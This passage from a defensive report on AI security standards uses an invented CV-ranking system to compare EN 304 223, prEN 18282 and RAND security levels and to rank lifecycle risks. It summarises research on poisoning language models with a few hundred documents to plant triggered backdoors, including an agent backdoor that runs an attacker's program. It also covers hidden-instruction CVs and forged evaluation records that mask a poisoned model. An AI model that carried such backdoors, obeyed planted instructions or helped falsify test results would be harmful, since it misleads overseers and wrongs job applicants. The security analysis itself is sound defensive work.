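Developers must ensure that every system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. Independent security testers are recommended but not required. The company could therefore have its own engineers test the ranking system, even the people who built it, and still conform.

Suppose a company's engineers test a CV-ranking system by hiding instructions in 100 CVs, and 40 of them reach the top of the ranking. The company records the result and releases the system anyway, having met the requirement to test. An employer could object that the system does not withstand attacks, but EN 304 223 sets no acceptance criterion, meaning a test result, fixed in advance, that a system must reach before release. The employer and the company would therefore have no agreed way to decide whether 40 successful attacks were too many.

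Other provisions help a little. The company has to manage the risks it identifies and tell System Operators about threats that it "cannot" resolve. That wording arguably doesn't cover a threat that the company could resolve but finds too expensive to fix. Sharing the test findings is only recommended, so employers might never see the figure of 40.

The standard also does not protect the release decision, which is the recorded decision to put a system or update into use based on test results. No provision specifies who may make this decision or requires the company to record the reasons for it. The general duties to protect sensitive data and other assets could cover a test report, but a manager who overruled a failed test would not clearly breach any provision.

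### The draft standard for Article 15(5)

CEN and CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 at the Commission's request, and an annex relates it to the AI Act. It is written for providers of high-risk systems, though others can use it. It covers only AI-specific threats, whereas EN 304 223 also covers ordinary practices such as access control and staff training.

CEN-CENELEC publishes the contents list, the introduction and some of the definitions for free, and national standards bodies sell the full draft. According to the contents list, the provider first establishes the circumstances in which the system operates, then identifies its vulnerabilities, the threats that could exploit them and the resulting risks. The provider then selects measures, tests them and documents the result.

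The clause on measures closely follows Article 15(5), with a subclause for each of the 25 combinations. CEN-CENELEC defines a control as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of threats or attacks over time. This supports reading the article's unclear verb "control for" as a duty to limit damage.

A separate subclause covers threats to generative AI models, and the definitions include direct and indirect prompt injection. Judging by the page numbers, this subclause is at most about a page long, compared with at least two pages for data poisoning. That is little space for the attacks most relevant to a ranking system built on a language model.

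The draft devotes a full clause to testing. Its headings include lifecycle triggers, poisoning resistance, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team testing (in which testers act as attackers) and acceptance criteria. EN 304 223 has no equivalent to several of these. CEN-CENELEC describes the draft as providing "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But the subclause on acceptance criteria shares a page with parts of four others, so it is unlikely to contain detailed thresholds for every attack. It may leave providers to set their own.

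The introduction also lets a provider use an alternative where a technique is not reasonably attainable and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible while defences are still developing, but two companies could follow the same standard and have quite different protection. An assessor would need to read the justifications as well as the declaration of conformity.

The draft also depends on other unfinished documents. It contains no risk-management system of its own, and the provider is meant to use it with the other standards for the Act. A version of the risk-management standard, prEN 18228, was completed in December 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed it as under development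 in July 2026, along with prEN 18282 and the standards on datasets and logging.

National bodies collected comments on prEN 18282 from mid-May to mid-July 2026. The German listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July as the closing date. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result by early December. According to a catalogue entry from the comment period, they expected to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. That date could also slip, since the same entry gives August 2025 as the due date for submitting the draft for comment, and the draft was not submitted until May 2026.

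If CEN and CENELEC publish the standard in January, the company will have less than eleven months before its duties begin, and the Commission will still have to assess and cite it in that time. The company can use the draft to plan its work, but CEN and CENELEC warn that the draft may change without notice, and nobody can yet claim conformity with a finished standard.

### NIST's documents and ISO/IEC 27090

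Three NIST documents offer voluntary guidance on AI security. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks describes what attackers can do and where known defences fall short. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in 2024, adds AI-specific tasks to NIST's general guidance for software developers. A preliminary draft released in December 2025 applies NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

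ETSI's EN 304 223 cites the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, although the 2025 edition came out months before the standard did. The reference is informative, so the older edition does not change any requirement, but a company that relies on it could miss newer attacks.

ISO/IEC 27090 will be international guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN and CENELEC adapted its definition of data poisoning for prEN 18282. The shared definition should help companies that sell both inside and outside Europe, but following ISO/IEC 27090 will not by itself give them a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

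| Document | Latest known status | What an assessor can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | Checking for basic security practices at each stage |
| prEN 18282 | Draft; comments closed July 2026 | Checking that the provider has considered every attack in Article 15(5) |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft in May 2026 | Guidance on threats, in internationally agreed terms |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Published 2025 | Choosing attacks to test, and judging claims about defences |
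| NIST's secure development practices | Published 2024 | Reviewing how a developer builds generative AI |

### Is a common baseline enough?

Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for EN 304 223, argues that organisations need clear, practical guidance as AI enters critical services. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes the standard as a shared baseline for vendors, system integrators and operators. It could help small firms most because it is only 16 pages long and free, whereas DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft of prEN 18282. A company with ten employees can start on an inventory of its models and data without hiring a specialist.

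A shared baseline also simplifies contracts. An employer in one country can ask a supplier in another to meet a numbered provision, such as releasing cryptographic hashes for model components. Both know what the provision requires, and the employer can check whether the supplier has met it. Without a common text, the supplier might receive a different security questionnaire from every customer.

But some of the duties are hard for small organisations to meet. System Operators have to test a system before they deploy it, with support from the Developer. Under ETSI's definitions, this duty could apply to a shop with five staff that connects the ranking system to its recruitment software. The shop could realistically do little more than run a test that the company had prepared.

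The standard warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Cadzow also said that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems as a result of the work, which overstates what a baseline can do.

A more serious objection is that EN 304 223's requirements do not scale with risk. The same 72 provisions apply to a tool that suggests captions for holiday photographs and to one that ranks job applicants. System Operators make the main adjustment by choosing controls based on factors including cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". An employer might tolerate a risk because applicants would bear most of the harm. Article 9 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires the provider to address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider that followed only the ETSI standard could therefore fail to meet the Act's requirements.

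The standard also contains no numerical thresholds. Compliance with some provisions is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Other provisions use words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate", so even a careless company can claim to meet them.

Adding numerical thresholds would not be simple, because the effect of a given success rate depends on how many people try the attack. If a rule allowed an attack to succeed once in 1,000 attempts, and 5,000 applicants each tried it once, independently, the chance of at least one success would be $1-(1-0.001)^{5000}$, or more than 99%. The harm from a single success also varies by attack. One rigged interview might be tolerable, but one successful extraction of the training records could expose everyone in them. A useful threshold would have to specify the attack, the number of attempts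 and the acceptable harm, which a short baseline for all AI systems cannot do. EN 304 223 is better used as a minimum, with the provider setting stricter criteria for its own system before testing begins.

### The dispute over how the AI Act standards are made

CEN and CENELEC write the standards for the Act in a joint committee called JTC 21, which they set up in 2021. Delays in this work were one reason the high-risk duties were postponed. In October 2025 the two bodies' technical board adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). A draft that wins a positive vote at the public enquiry can now be published without the usual Formal Vote on the final text. The board also asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of experts already active in the committee.

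The case for speed is strong because small companies find it hardest to meet Article 15 without a cited standard, and one that arrived a week before the deadline would help them little.

Skipping the Formal Vote reduces scrutiny of the final text. National bodies vote on the draft at the enquiry, but not on the revisions the drafters then make in response to comments. If the drafters weakened the acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 after July 2026, national bodies might have no second vote to reject the change. Relying on small groups of already active experts also favours organisations that can afford to send staff to meetings for years.

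The Commission points to safeguards outside the committee. It assesses each finished standard before citing it. If the European Parliament or a member state objects after citation, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. Seven Commission officials were also registered as observers in JTC 21, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act and one from the unit for cybersecurity and digital privacy policy, whom the Commission described as less actively involved. The Commission can get technical advice from its research centre, but it says it cannot interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the text meets the legal requirements.

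Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of consultants who take part, and the minutes of meetings. The European Commission (2025) had already told the group that committee members could see membership lists and minutes on an internal platform, but that these could not be made public because of data protection and copyright. Anyone interested could apply to take part through a national standards body. When the group formally requested the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them.

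The complaint relies on the legal status of harmonised standards, which the EU's Court of Justice treats as part of EU law. In 2024 the Court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards. In an April 2026 letter, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho had also asked whether the Commission would replace deficient standards with its own common specifications.

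On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure greater transparency from the organisations that develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, and the complaint does not establish that any company weakened prEN 18282. But if the standard's acceptance criteria turn out to be lenient, a job applicant harmed by a system that met them would currently have no reliable way to learn who had argued for those criteria.

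## Deciding how strict the controls should be at each stage

ETSI's standard EN 304 223 sets duties for every stage of a system's life but does not rank the stages, so the company in the example has to decide where to be strictest. Equal strictness everywhere would waste effort. The company can correct one rigged ranking in an afternoon, but a false training record may go unnoticed for a year and then force it to rebuild the model. The strictest checks generally belong just before steps that are hard to reverse, especially training and release. A running system needs lighter checks that are fast and continuous, because attacks on it are frequent but their damage is mostly easier to undo.

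To apply this rule to a particular system, a company needs a threat model, which is a written account of who might attack the system, how they could do it and what would follow.

### The design-stage procedure

The company should start before it chooses a model or signs a contract, while the design is still easy to change. ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to document the business need, the AI security risks and the ways to reduce them when they decide whether to create a system. The company might conclude that a searchable CV database would meet its customers' needs without ranking candidates, which would remove the risk of someone manipulating the rankings.

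If the company goes ahead, it first describes the circumstances of use. CEN-CENELEC's draft distinguishes a system's environment, the long-term factors that affect its security, from its circumstances, the short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk. The ranking system's environment includes the employers' recruitment software and the contractor's labelling platform. One of its circumstances is the night before a hiring deadline, when thousands of applications arrive and no recruiter is reading them. An attack is easiest during those hours, which a team would overlook if it described only the environment.

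Next, the company would list its assets: the application records, labels, downloaded model, fine-tuned model, system prompt and logs. It should also include the test applications and test results, which are easy to forget because they do not ship with the product. ETSI's standard requires the list to show how the assets depend on one another. Recording these dependencies shows that someone who can edit the labels can change the model, even without access to the model file.

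The team then looks for vulnerabilities and threats. A vulnerability is a weakness, such as labelling software that lets one person change a label without review. A threat is whatever might exploit it, such as an employee whom somebody has paid to favour a certificate. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, distinguish four classes of attacker, which make a useful checklist:

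- outsiders with no legitimate access, who work through indirect channels such as public data
- insiders, such as labellers, who corrupt data where it is created
- intermediaries who control components in transit, such as the operator of a model repository
- end users who abuse an interface that they have permission to use.

Job applicants do not fit neatly into any of these classes because they have no account on the ranking system but write most of its input. A team that used the checklist mechanically could miss them.

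The team should also look for functions the system does not need. If the downloaded model can read images as well as text, an applicant could hide an instruction in a photograph. ETSI requires Developers to manage this kind of risk, and the company could do so by blocking images.

The next step is to rank the risks. CEN-CENELEC defines a cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss or disruption and the probability of the incident that causes it. A note to the definition refers to harm to an organisation, which is too narrow for this system. A rigged ranking of applicants barely harms the company until somebody discovers it, but it immediately harms an applicant who misses an interview. The AI Act's own definition of risk, which the draft also reproduces, is not limited to organisations, and the company should count harm to applicants.

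For each serious risk, the team then chooses measures and notes what risk would remain. A simple measure can be better than a more advanced one. For example, requiring two labellers to agree on every record would roughly double the labelling bill, but it would prevent a single employee from inserting the invented certificate. The company could decide that this protection is worth more than an expensive tool for monitoring the finished model.

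Someone has to accept the risk that remains. The record should name that person and state the risk, the reason for accepting it, the date, and the event that would reopen the decision. For example, the head of product might accept the risk that a backdoor in the downloaded model survives testing, because no affordable supplier shares its training records, and agree to reconsider when one does. The person who signs needs the authority to delay the release. Because applicants have no say in the decision, someone outside the product team should sign too.

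The procedure continues after development starts. ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to address the security risks that arise whenever they introduce or update a setting, at any stage. They would therefore need to revisit the threat model when they compress the model from 32 bits to 8 or give it a new system prompt.

### Four questions for ranking a stage

To compare stages, the company can ask who can reach each one, how long a compromise would stay hidden, what it would cost to undo and how much harm it could do. A simple formula shows how the answers combine:

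$$\text{expected loss} = p\,(h\,t + c)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that someone compromises the stage in a given year, which depends partly on how many people can access it. The harm per day is $h$, the number of days before anyone notices is $t$, and the cost of undoing the damage is $c$. The time $t$ matters so much because it multiplies the daily harm. A fault that misplaces two applicants a day affects 730 people if it goes unnoticed for a year, more than seven times as many as a fault that misplaces 100 and is noticed the same day.

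Few companies could estimate these quantities confidently, or express the harm of an unfair rejection in the same unit as an engineer's salary. Rough scores from 1 (low) to 3 (high) are more realistic. The table gives these scores for four ways of compromising the ranking system.

| Compromise | Who can reach it | Time hidden | Cost to undo | Possible harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | The contractor's labellers and the company's data staff (2) | Months or years (3) | Retraining, retesting and replacing the model at every employer (3) | Biased rankings at every employer (3) | 11 |
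| Tampered model file | The supplier, the repository's operator, or anyone who takes over their accounts (2) | Minutes if a trusted hash exists, otherwise months (2) | A clean file, and perhaps new fine-tuning (2) | Biased rankings at every employer, or malware inside the company (3) | 9 |
| Altered test results | A few people at the laboratory and the company (1) | Until somebody repeats the tests (2) | New tests, plus a recall if the system is already on sale (2) | None alone, but any other fault can get through (3) | 8 |
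| Malicious application | Any applicant (3) | Days, often until the interview (1) | A new ranking for one vacancy (1) | One unfair interview (1) | 6 |

The scores in this illustrative ranking are judgements about an invented system, and small changes in the assumptions alter the order. If a trick for hiding instructions in CVs spread online and thousands of applicants used it, the harm from malicious applications would rise to 3 and their total to 8, the same as for altered test results. If the company could check every model file against a trusted hash, the total for a tampered file would also fall to 8.

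Although malicious applications come last in the table, they are the attack the company is most likely to face, probably within days of release. The company needs a filter for hidden text from the start, but the low total is a reason to spend most of the security budget elsewhere.

Altered test results score highly for harm because they can hide other attacks. Batzolis and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who takes over the automated pipeline that builds and releases a model. The attacker inserts a poisoned model, changes the evaluation records so that the model appears to pass, turns off its output filters and suppresses alerts to the defenders. The company should therefore keep its test results on a system that the people and software building the model cannot change.

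### Why poisoned data is harder to undo than a leaked password

Suppose a recruiter's password leaks. An administrator resets it, ends any open sessions and checks the logs for misuse. If the intruder did nothing, the incident is over within hours and the model is unchanged. A reset would not be enough if the intruder had copied CVs or replaced the model, but it would prevent further access with the leaked password.

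Deleting a poisoned record does not repair a model that has already learned from it, because the record's effect is not stored in a separate set of parameters. Engineers have to identify the poisoned records, remove them, fine-tune again from a clean starting point, repeat the tests and replace the model at every employer. Employers may then have to reconsider applicants whom the old model ranked.

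ETSI recommends that System Operators be able to restore a "known good state". That state is usually easy to identify after a password leak, but after a data poisoning attack, an operator may have twelve earlier versions of the model and not know which predate the attack. Unless it kept records of which data went into each version, it may have to discard them all.

The cost also depends on whether somebody poisoned the fine-tuning or the original training. The company could repeat the fine-tuning on one million application records, which would be a nuisance, but it might be unable to repeat the original training of the downloaded model because it has neither the data nor the money. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The ranking system would use a much smaller model,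 but if that model were poisoned, the company would probably have to wait for its supplier or switch to another one.

False labels are much cheaper to fix if the company finds them before training, when it can throw out the batch and ask for a new one. A check on incoming labels is therefore worth more than an equally accurate check on the finished model.

### Baseline, harm or attacker

Regulators and standards bodies have three main ways to decide how strict controls should be. They can apply one baseline to every system, increase duties with the harm a system could do, or increase security levels with the attacker's ability.

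A single baseline such as ETSI's works even when a company misjudges its own risk. A firm that wrongly believes nobody would attack it still has to keep an inventory and release hashes. The baseline can also extend to suppliers, since ETSI requires due diligence on outside providers and recommends making sure they follow the standard too. Its main weakness is that the requirements do not rise with the risk. Batzolis and colleagues add that ETSI offers high-level guidance without analysing the separate activities within each stage. A company could meet the baseline with thorough controls on its servers and superficial ones on its labels.

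The AI Act imposes stricter duties on uses that could do more harm. This makes sense because a provider knows what its system is for but can only guess who will attack it, and because applicants cannot choose how well an employer protects them. But the harm a use could do does not show which stages of the system's production need the strictest controls. Article 15 requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and leaves the provider to decide where to be strict. The high-risk label also comes late in production, and the supplier that trained the downloaded model may not have known at the time that anyone would use it to rank applicants.

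Scaling controls to the attacker gives engineers a more concrete target. Testers can imitate a criminal group with a certain budget, and a customer can ask whether the system withstood the attack. RAND developed the best-known version of this approach. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels.

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop | A possible case for the ranking system |
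|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | A student tries common passwords |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or opportunistic effort | A criminal scans the internet for unpatched recruitment software |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | An engineer at the company copies the model before leaving |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | An intelligence agency looks for people applying to defence firms |
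| 5 | Top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions | The same agency makes this one of its most important operations |

The main weakness is that the company has to guess who its attackers are, using a single scale that combines skill, money and access. The contractor's employee needs no technical skill to falsify a label, yet insiders appear only at level 3. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, and warned that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at level 2. RAND's levels also cover only the theft of model weights and deliberately leave out data poisoning, so a company could reach a high level and still train on corrupt records.

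A company can choose different levels for different assets and stages. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. It suggests that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. The same reasoning applies across the lifecycle. The company could plan for a dishonest insider when protecting labels and test results, a capable criminal when checking the downloaded model, and thousands of unskilled applicants when designing the upload page.

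The three approaches therefore work best together. A baseline covers the basics everywhere, the harm a use could cause determines how much remaining risk is acceptable, and the attacker assumed for each asset determines how hard the tests should be.

### What the strictest level looks like

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed requirements for the top level. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026 and published in May, by a non-profit task force that consulted security staff from leading AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft is intended mainly for laboratories close to fully automating their own AI research. It assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion.

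The draft adds requirements to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Even at the highest level, the strictness of the controls depends on what each part of the system can access. The laboratory develops and runs its models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the most sensitive models are kept in separate enclaves that run only tested and cryptographically signed code, while researchers can experiment more freely elsewhere.

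Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, which slows an undetected thief. At one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days. This control does not suit every system. If the ranking system's model occupied seven gigabytes, copying it over the same connection would take less than 16 hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they require other controls where it is not.

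Much of the draft covers measures that take years to prepare. Chip designers have to build security features into AI processors before manufacture, so a laboratory cannot add them after an attack. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Laboratories therefore need to choose a security level at the design stage.

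The draft gives the least assurance about training data. All outside data must be held in an isolated area while automated tools scan it for poisoning and other attacks. People then review all or a sample of what the tools flag. An application record with an invented certificate looks ordinary, so the tools could pass it without anyone reading it. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers and list the problem among their open questions. They also doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

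The company has no reason to build such a facility for the ranking system. It could still copy the isolated waiting area, which might be just a separate storage account where labels stay until a second team has checked them.

### A lifecycle divided by attackers

A company setting controls stage by stage also has to decide where each stage begins and ends. ETSI's development stage includes labelling, fine-tuning and testing, which expose different assets to different people. Batzolis and colleagues, whose model appeared in August 2026, instead start a new stage wherever there is a significant change in who could attack, what they could reach or how they would gain access. Their model has 32 stages in four layers.

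| Layer | Stages | Examples from the ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 6 | Obtaining past applications, labelling them, recording their origin |
| Model | 9 | Acquiring the downloaded model, fine-tuning, compression, testing under attack |
| Distribution | 5 | Storing released models, managing software dependencies, sending updates |
| Application | 12 | Checking CVs for hidden text, ranking, monitoring, retirement |

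Separate layers for day-to-day operations and governance run alongside these. Thirteen of the 32 stages cover activities that earlier frameworks had merged with others or left out. For instance, the framework separates evaluation, which measures what a system can do, from red teaming, which measures how well it withstands attack. A company using it would be less likely to mistake a good accuracy score for evidence of security. The release decision has no stage of its own. Release happens at the handoff between the model and distribution layers, so a company that assigns an owner to each stage should also assign one to that handoff.

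Batzolis and colleagues also mapped the AI Act, NIST's risk-management framework and ISO/IEC 42001 to the layers. Of the 11 provisions they assigned to the data and model layers, 10 shape decisions, such as which data to collect. All 22 provisions they placed at the end of the model layer or later require evidence, such as logs and incident reports. They conclude that the paperwork accumulates after training has already made the most important choices hard to reverse.

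The general pattern is convincing, but the numbers are less certain. The researchers sorted the provisions themselves and accept that others might place some differently. The mapping behind the count also omits Article 15, which applies from design onwards. Their statement that enforcement is "absent" in the early layers is too strong, because a provider that breaches Article 10's rules on training data faces the same maximum fine as it would for breaching its later duties. However, there is no outside check before training begins, so nobody independent confirms that the records the data team hands to the model team are complete. The company could partly fill this gap by forbidding its engineers to train on any batch of data without a record of its origin.

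The researchers derived the model from existing literature and have not yet tested whether it helps companies find more attacks. A firm with ten employees will also struggle to analyse the model's 32 stages. The researchers suggest starting with the four layers and the three handoffs between them, then adding the 13 new stages.

### Evidence that the company ranked its risks

An assessor should be able to trace a risk from the threat model to a control and then to a test. A contract clause added because someone identified a danger in time is stronger evidence than a polished diagram.

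| Evidence | What the assessor should find |
|---|---|
| Threat model with its full version history | A first version older than the choice of model and the labelling contract, and a new one after each significant change |
| Asset inventory | The contractor, the laboratory, the test data and the test results, with their dependencies |
| Ranked list of risks | A reason for each score, and harm to applicants as well as to the company |
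| One serious risk, followed to the end | The resulting design change or contract clause, and a test of whether it works |
| Register of accepted risks | Names, dates, reasons and the events that reopen each decision |
| Recovery plan and a record of its test | The time needed to retrain from clean records, and how staff would identify a clean version |

The easiest way to spot a threat model written after the system was designed is to check its dates. If the only version dates from the week before the company signed its declaration of conformity, it cannot have influenced the design. File properties are easy to change, so the assessor should compare the document with emails, meeting notes and contracts from the same period.

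The content can also reveal that a threat model was written for the assessor. Such a model tends to match the finished product perfectly, with a control for every threat and no record of rejected designs or accepted risks. It may list the Act's attacks in the Act's order without naming anyone who could carry them out. It often omits the contractors who labelled the data, because a writer who starts from the finished software sees no trace of them. Another warning sign is a risk register in which one manager accepted every risk on the same afternoon.

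A threat model may be late for an honest reason, such as the company having built its system before these rules existed. Writing one late is still better than having none. The document should give the date it was actually written and list the decisions that were already too late to change. If an assessor asks which decision the threat model changed and nobody can name one, the company should repeat the analysis before it next retrains the AI model.

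## Securing training data

The company ranked poisoned records as its top risk, partly because they can stay hidden for months. Most of the protection has to come from controlling where data comes from and who can change it, because people who spot-check a large data set before training will usually miss a few hundred poisoned records. Experiments since 2025 show that this many can be enough to compromise a model.

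### How many poisoned records an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This suggested that large models were safer, because even 0.1% of a huge data set is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this by training 72 language models from scratch (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

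The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for every combination. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

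250 poisoned documents were enough to damage the output of models of every size tested, but 100 were not. The study measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and 250 documents produced rises above 200. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not protect it.

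The fine-tuning results matter more to the company, because fine-tuning is what it does itself. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German at a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. This equation fitted the GPT-3.5 results:

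$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the data set and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. On this curve, increasing the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. The researchers warn that other equations could fit similarly well, so the curve shows the trend and should not be used for exact predictions. The number needed also depends on training settings. With a data set of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

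If the ranking system behaved the same way, the contractor's employee would need to falsify fewer than 100 of its one million records. That data set is ten times larger than any in the fine-tuning tests, and ranking applicants is a different task, so the real number could be higher.

### Whether the backdoors last

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In one 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attack's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps, and how fast it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. When they put all the poisoned fine-tuning examples first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero. For GPT-3.5, about 100 examples that taught the model to answer in English reduced it to below 30%. But unlike the researchers, the company would not know which behaviour to train against.

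The backdoors in these experiments were simple, the largest model was mid-sized, and the models trained from scratch did not go through the full later training that commercial models receive. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues partly addressed these limitations in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and the hidden behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program.

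When each agent attempted every prompt 32 times, the largest issued the malicious command at least once on 92.7% of prompts and the smallest on 13.1%. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor.

The attack was much less effective with less poison. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with slightly fewer, 420,000 tokens in 250 documents. A complicated behaviour that has to survive later training may therefore need much more poison than a simple one.

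It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 1.3 billion parameters whose training data had been poisoned to make them favour one brand over another. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%, the opposite of the trend that Hu and colleagues found. A general preference may be easier to train away than a rare triggered action. Neither study tested models as large as today's leading ones, but a company that downloads a model of a few billion parameters is using one close to the sizes they tested.

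### What a random check can find

Suppose that 250 of the company's one million records are poisoned, and reviewers read $m$ records chosen at random. If they recognise a poisoned record with probability $r$, the chance that they find at least one is approximately:

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - r \cdot \frac{250}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{m}$$

If reviewers recognize every poisoned record they check ($r = 1$), checking 1,000 records gives them about a 22% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance requires checking about 12,000 records, which would take 200 hours at a minute each. If the attacker needed only 90 poisoned records, reviewers would have to check about 33,000 records for the same 95% chance.

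Real reviewers would do worse, because a falsified application looks like any other. If they recognised one poisoned record in ten, they would have to read about 120,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding one. Finding one also doesn't remove the rest, and even perfect reviewers who read 12,000 records would find only three of the 250 on average.

Provenance, the record of where data came from, when it was obtained and who changed it, makes finding the first false record much more useful. Suppose 50 labellers handled 20,000 records each, and one of them falsified all 250 of the false records. Once reviewers find one, the company can look up who labelled it and set aside everything that person touched. It loses 2% of its data and removes every false record. Without provenance, it would have to search the other 988,000 records. Access control helps earlier, by limiting how many people could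 have planted the false records.

### The agencies' stage-by-stage table

The fullest official guidance on this work is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It sets out data-security work for six stages taken from NIST's risk-management framework. The table below matches these stages to ETSI's stages and to the ranking system.

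| Stage in the guidance | ETSI stage | Data-security work | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Design | Threat modelling, security and privacy measures from the start | The company decides which sources to accept |
| Collect and process data | Development | Integrity, authenticity, encryption, access control, secure transfer | It receives and checks records and labels |
| Build and use model | Development | Protection from tampering, a secure training environment | It freezes and signs the training set |
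| Verify and validate | Development | Security tests, attack tests, checks on data integrity | It confirms that the test data has not changed |
| Deploy and use | Deployment | Strict access, secure interfaces, monitoring for anomalies | Employers upload applications over a protected connection |
| Operate and monitor | Maintenance | Risk assessments, breach monitoring, incident response, secure deletion | It traces a suspicious ranking to the records behind it |

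The agencies see risks from the data supply chain at all six stages and risks from maliciously modified data at every stage after the first. The guidance is voluntary and written mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, so both employers and the company can apply it.

### Choosing sources

The company should ask who can write to each possible source of training data. Employers supply the past applications, and the contractor supplies the labels. If the company also included job advertisements from public websites to teach the model the vocabulary of more occupations, anyone who can post an advertisement could write to its training data.

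Public sources of training data have often been poorly protected. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows two cheap ways to exploit them. One uses expired domain names. Many large image data sets are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. For $60 or less, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each data set the paper examined.

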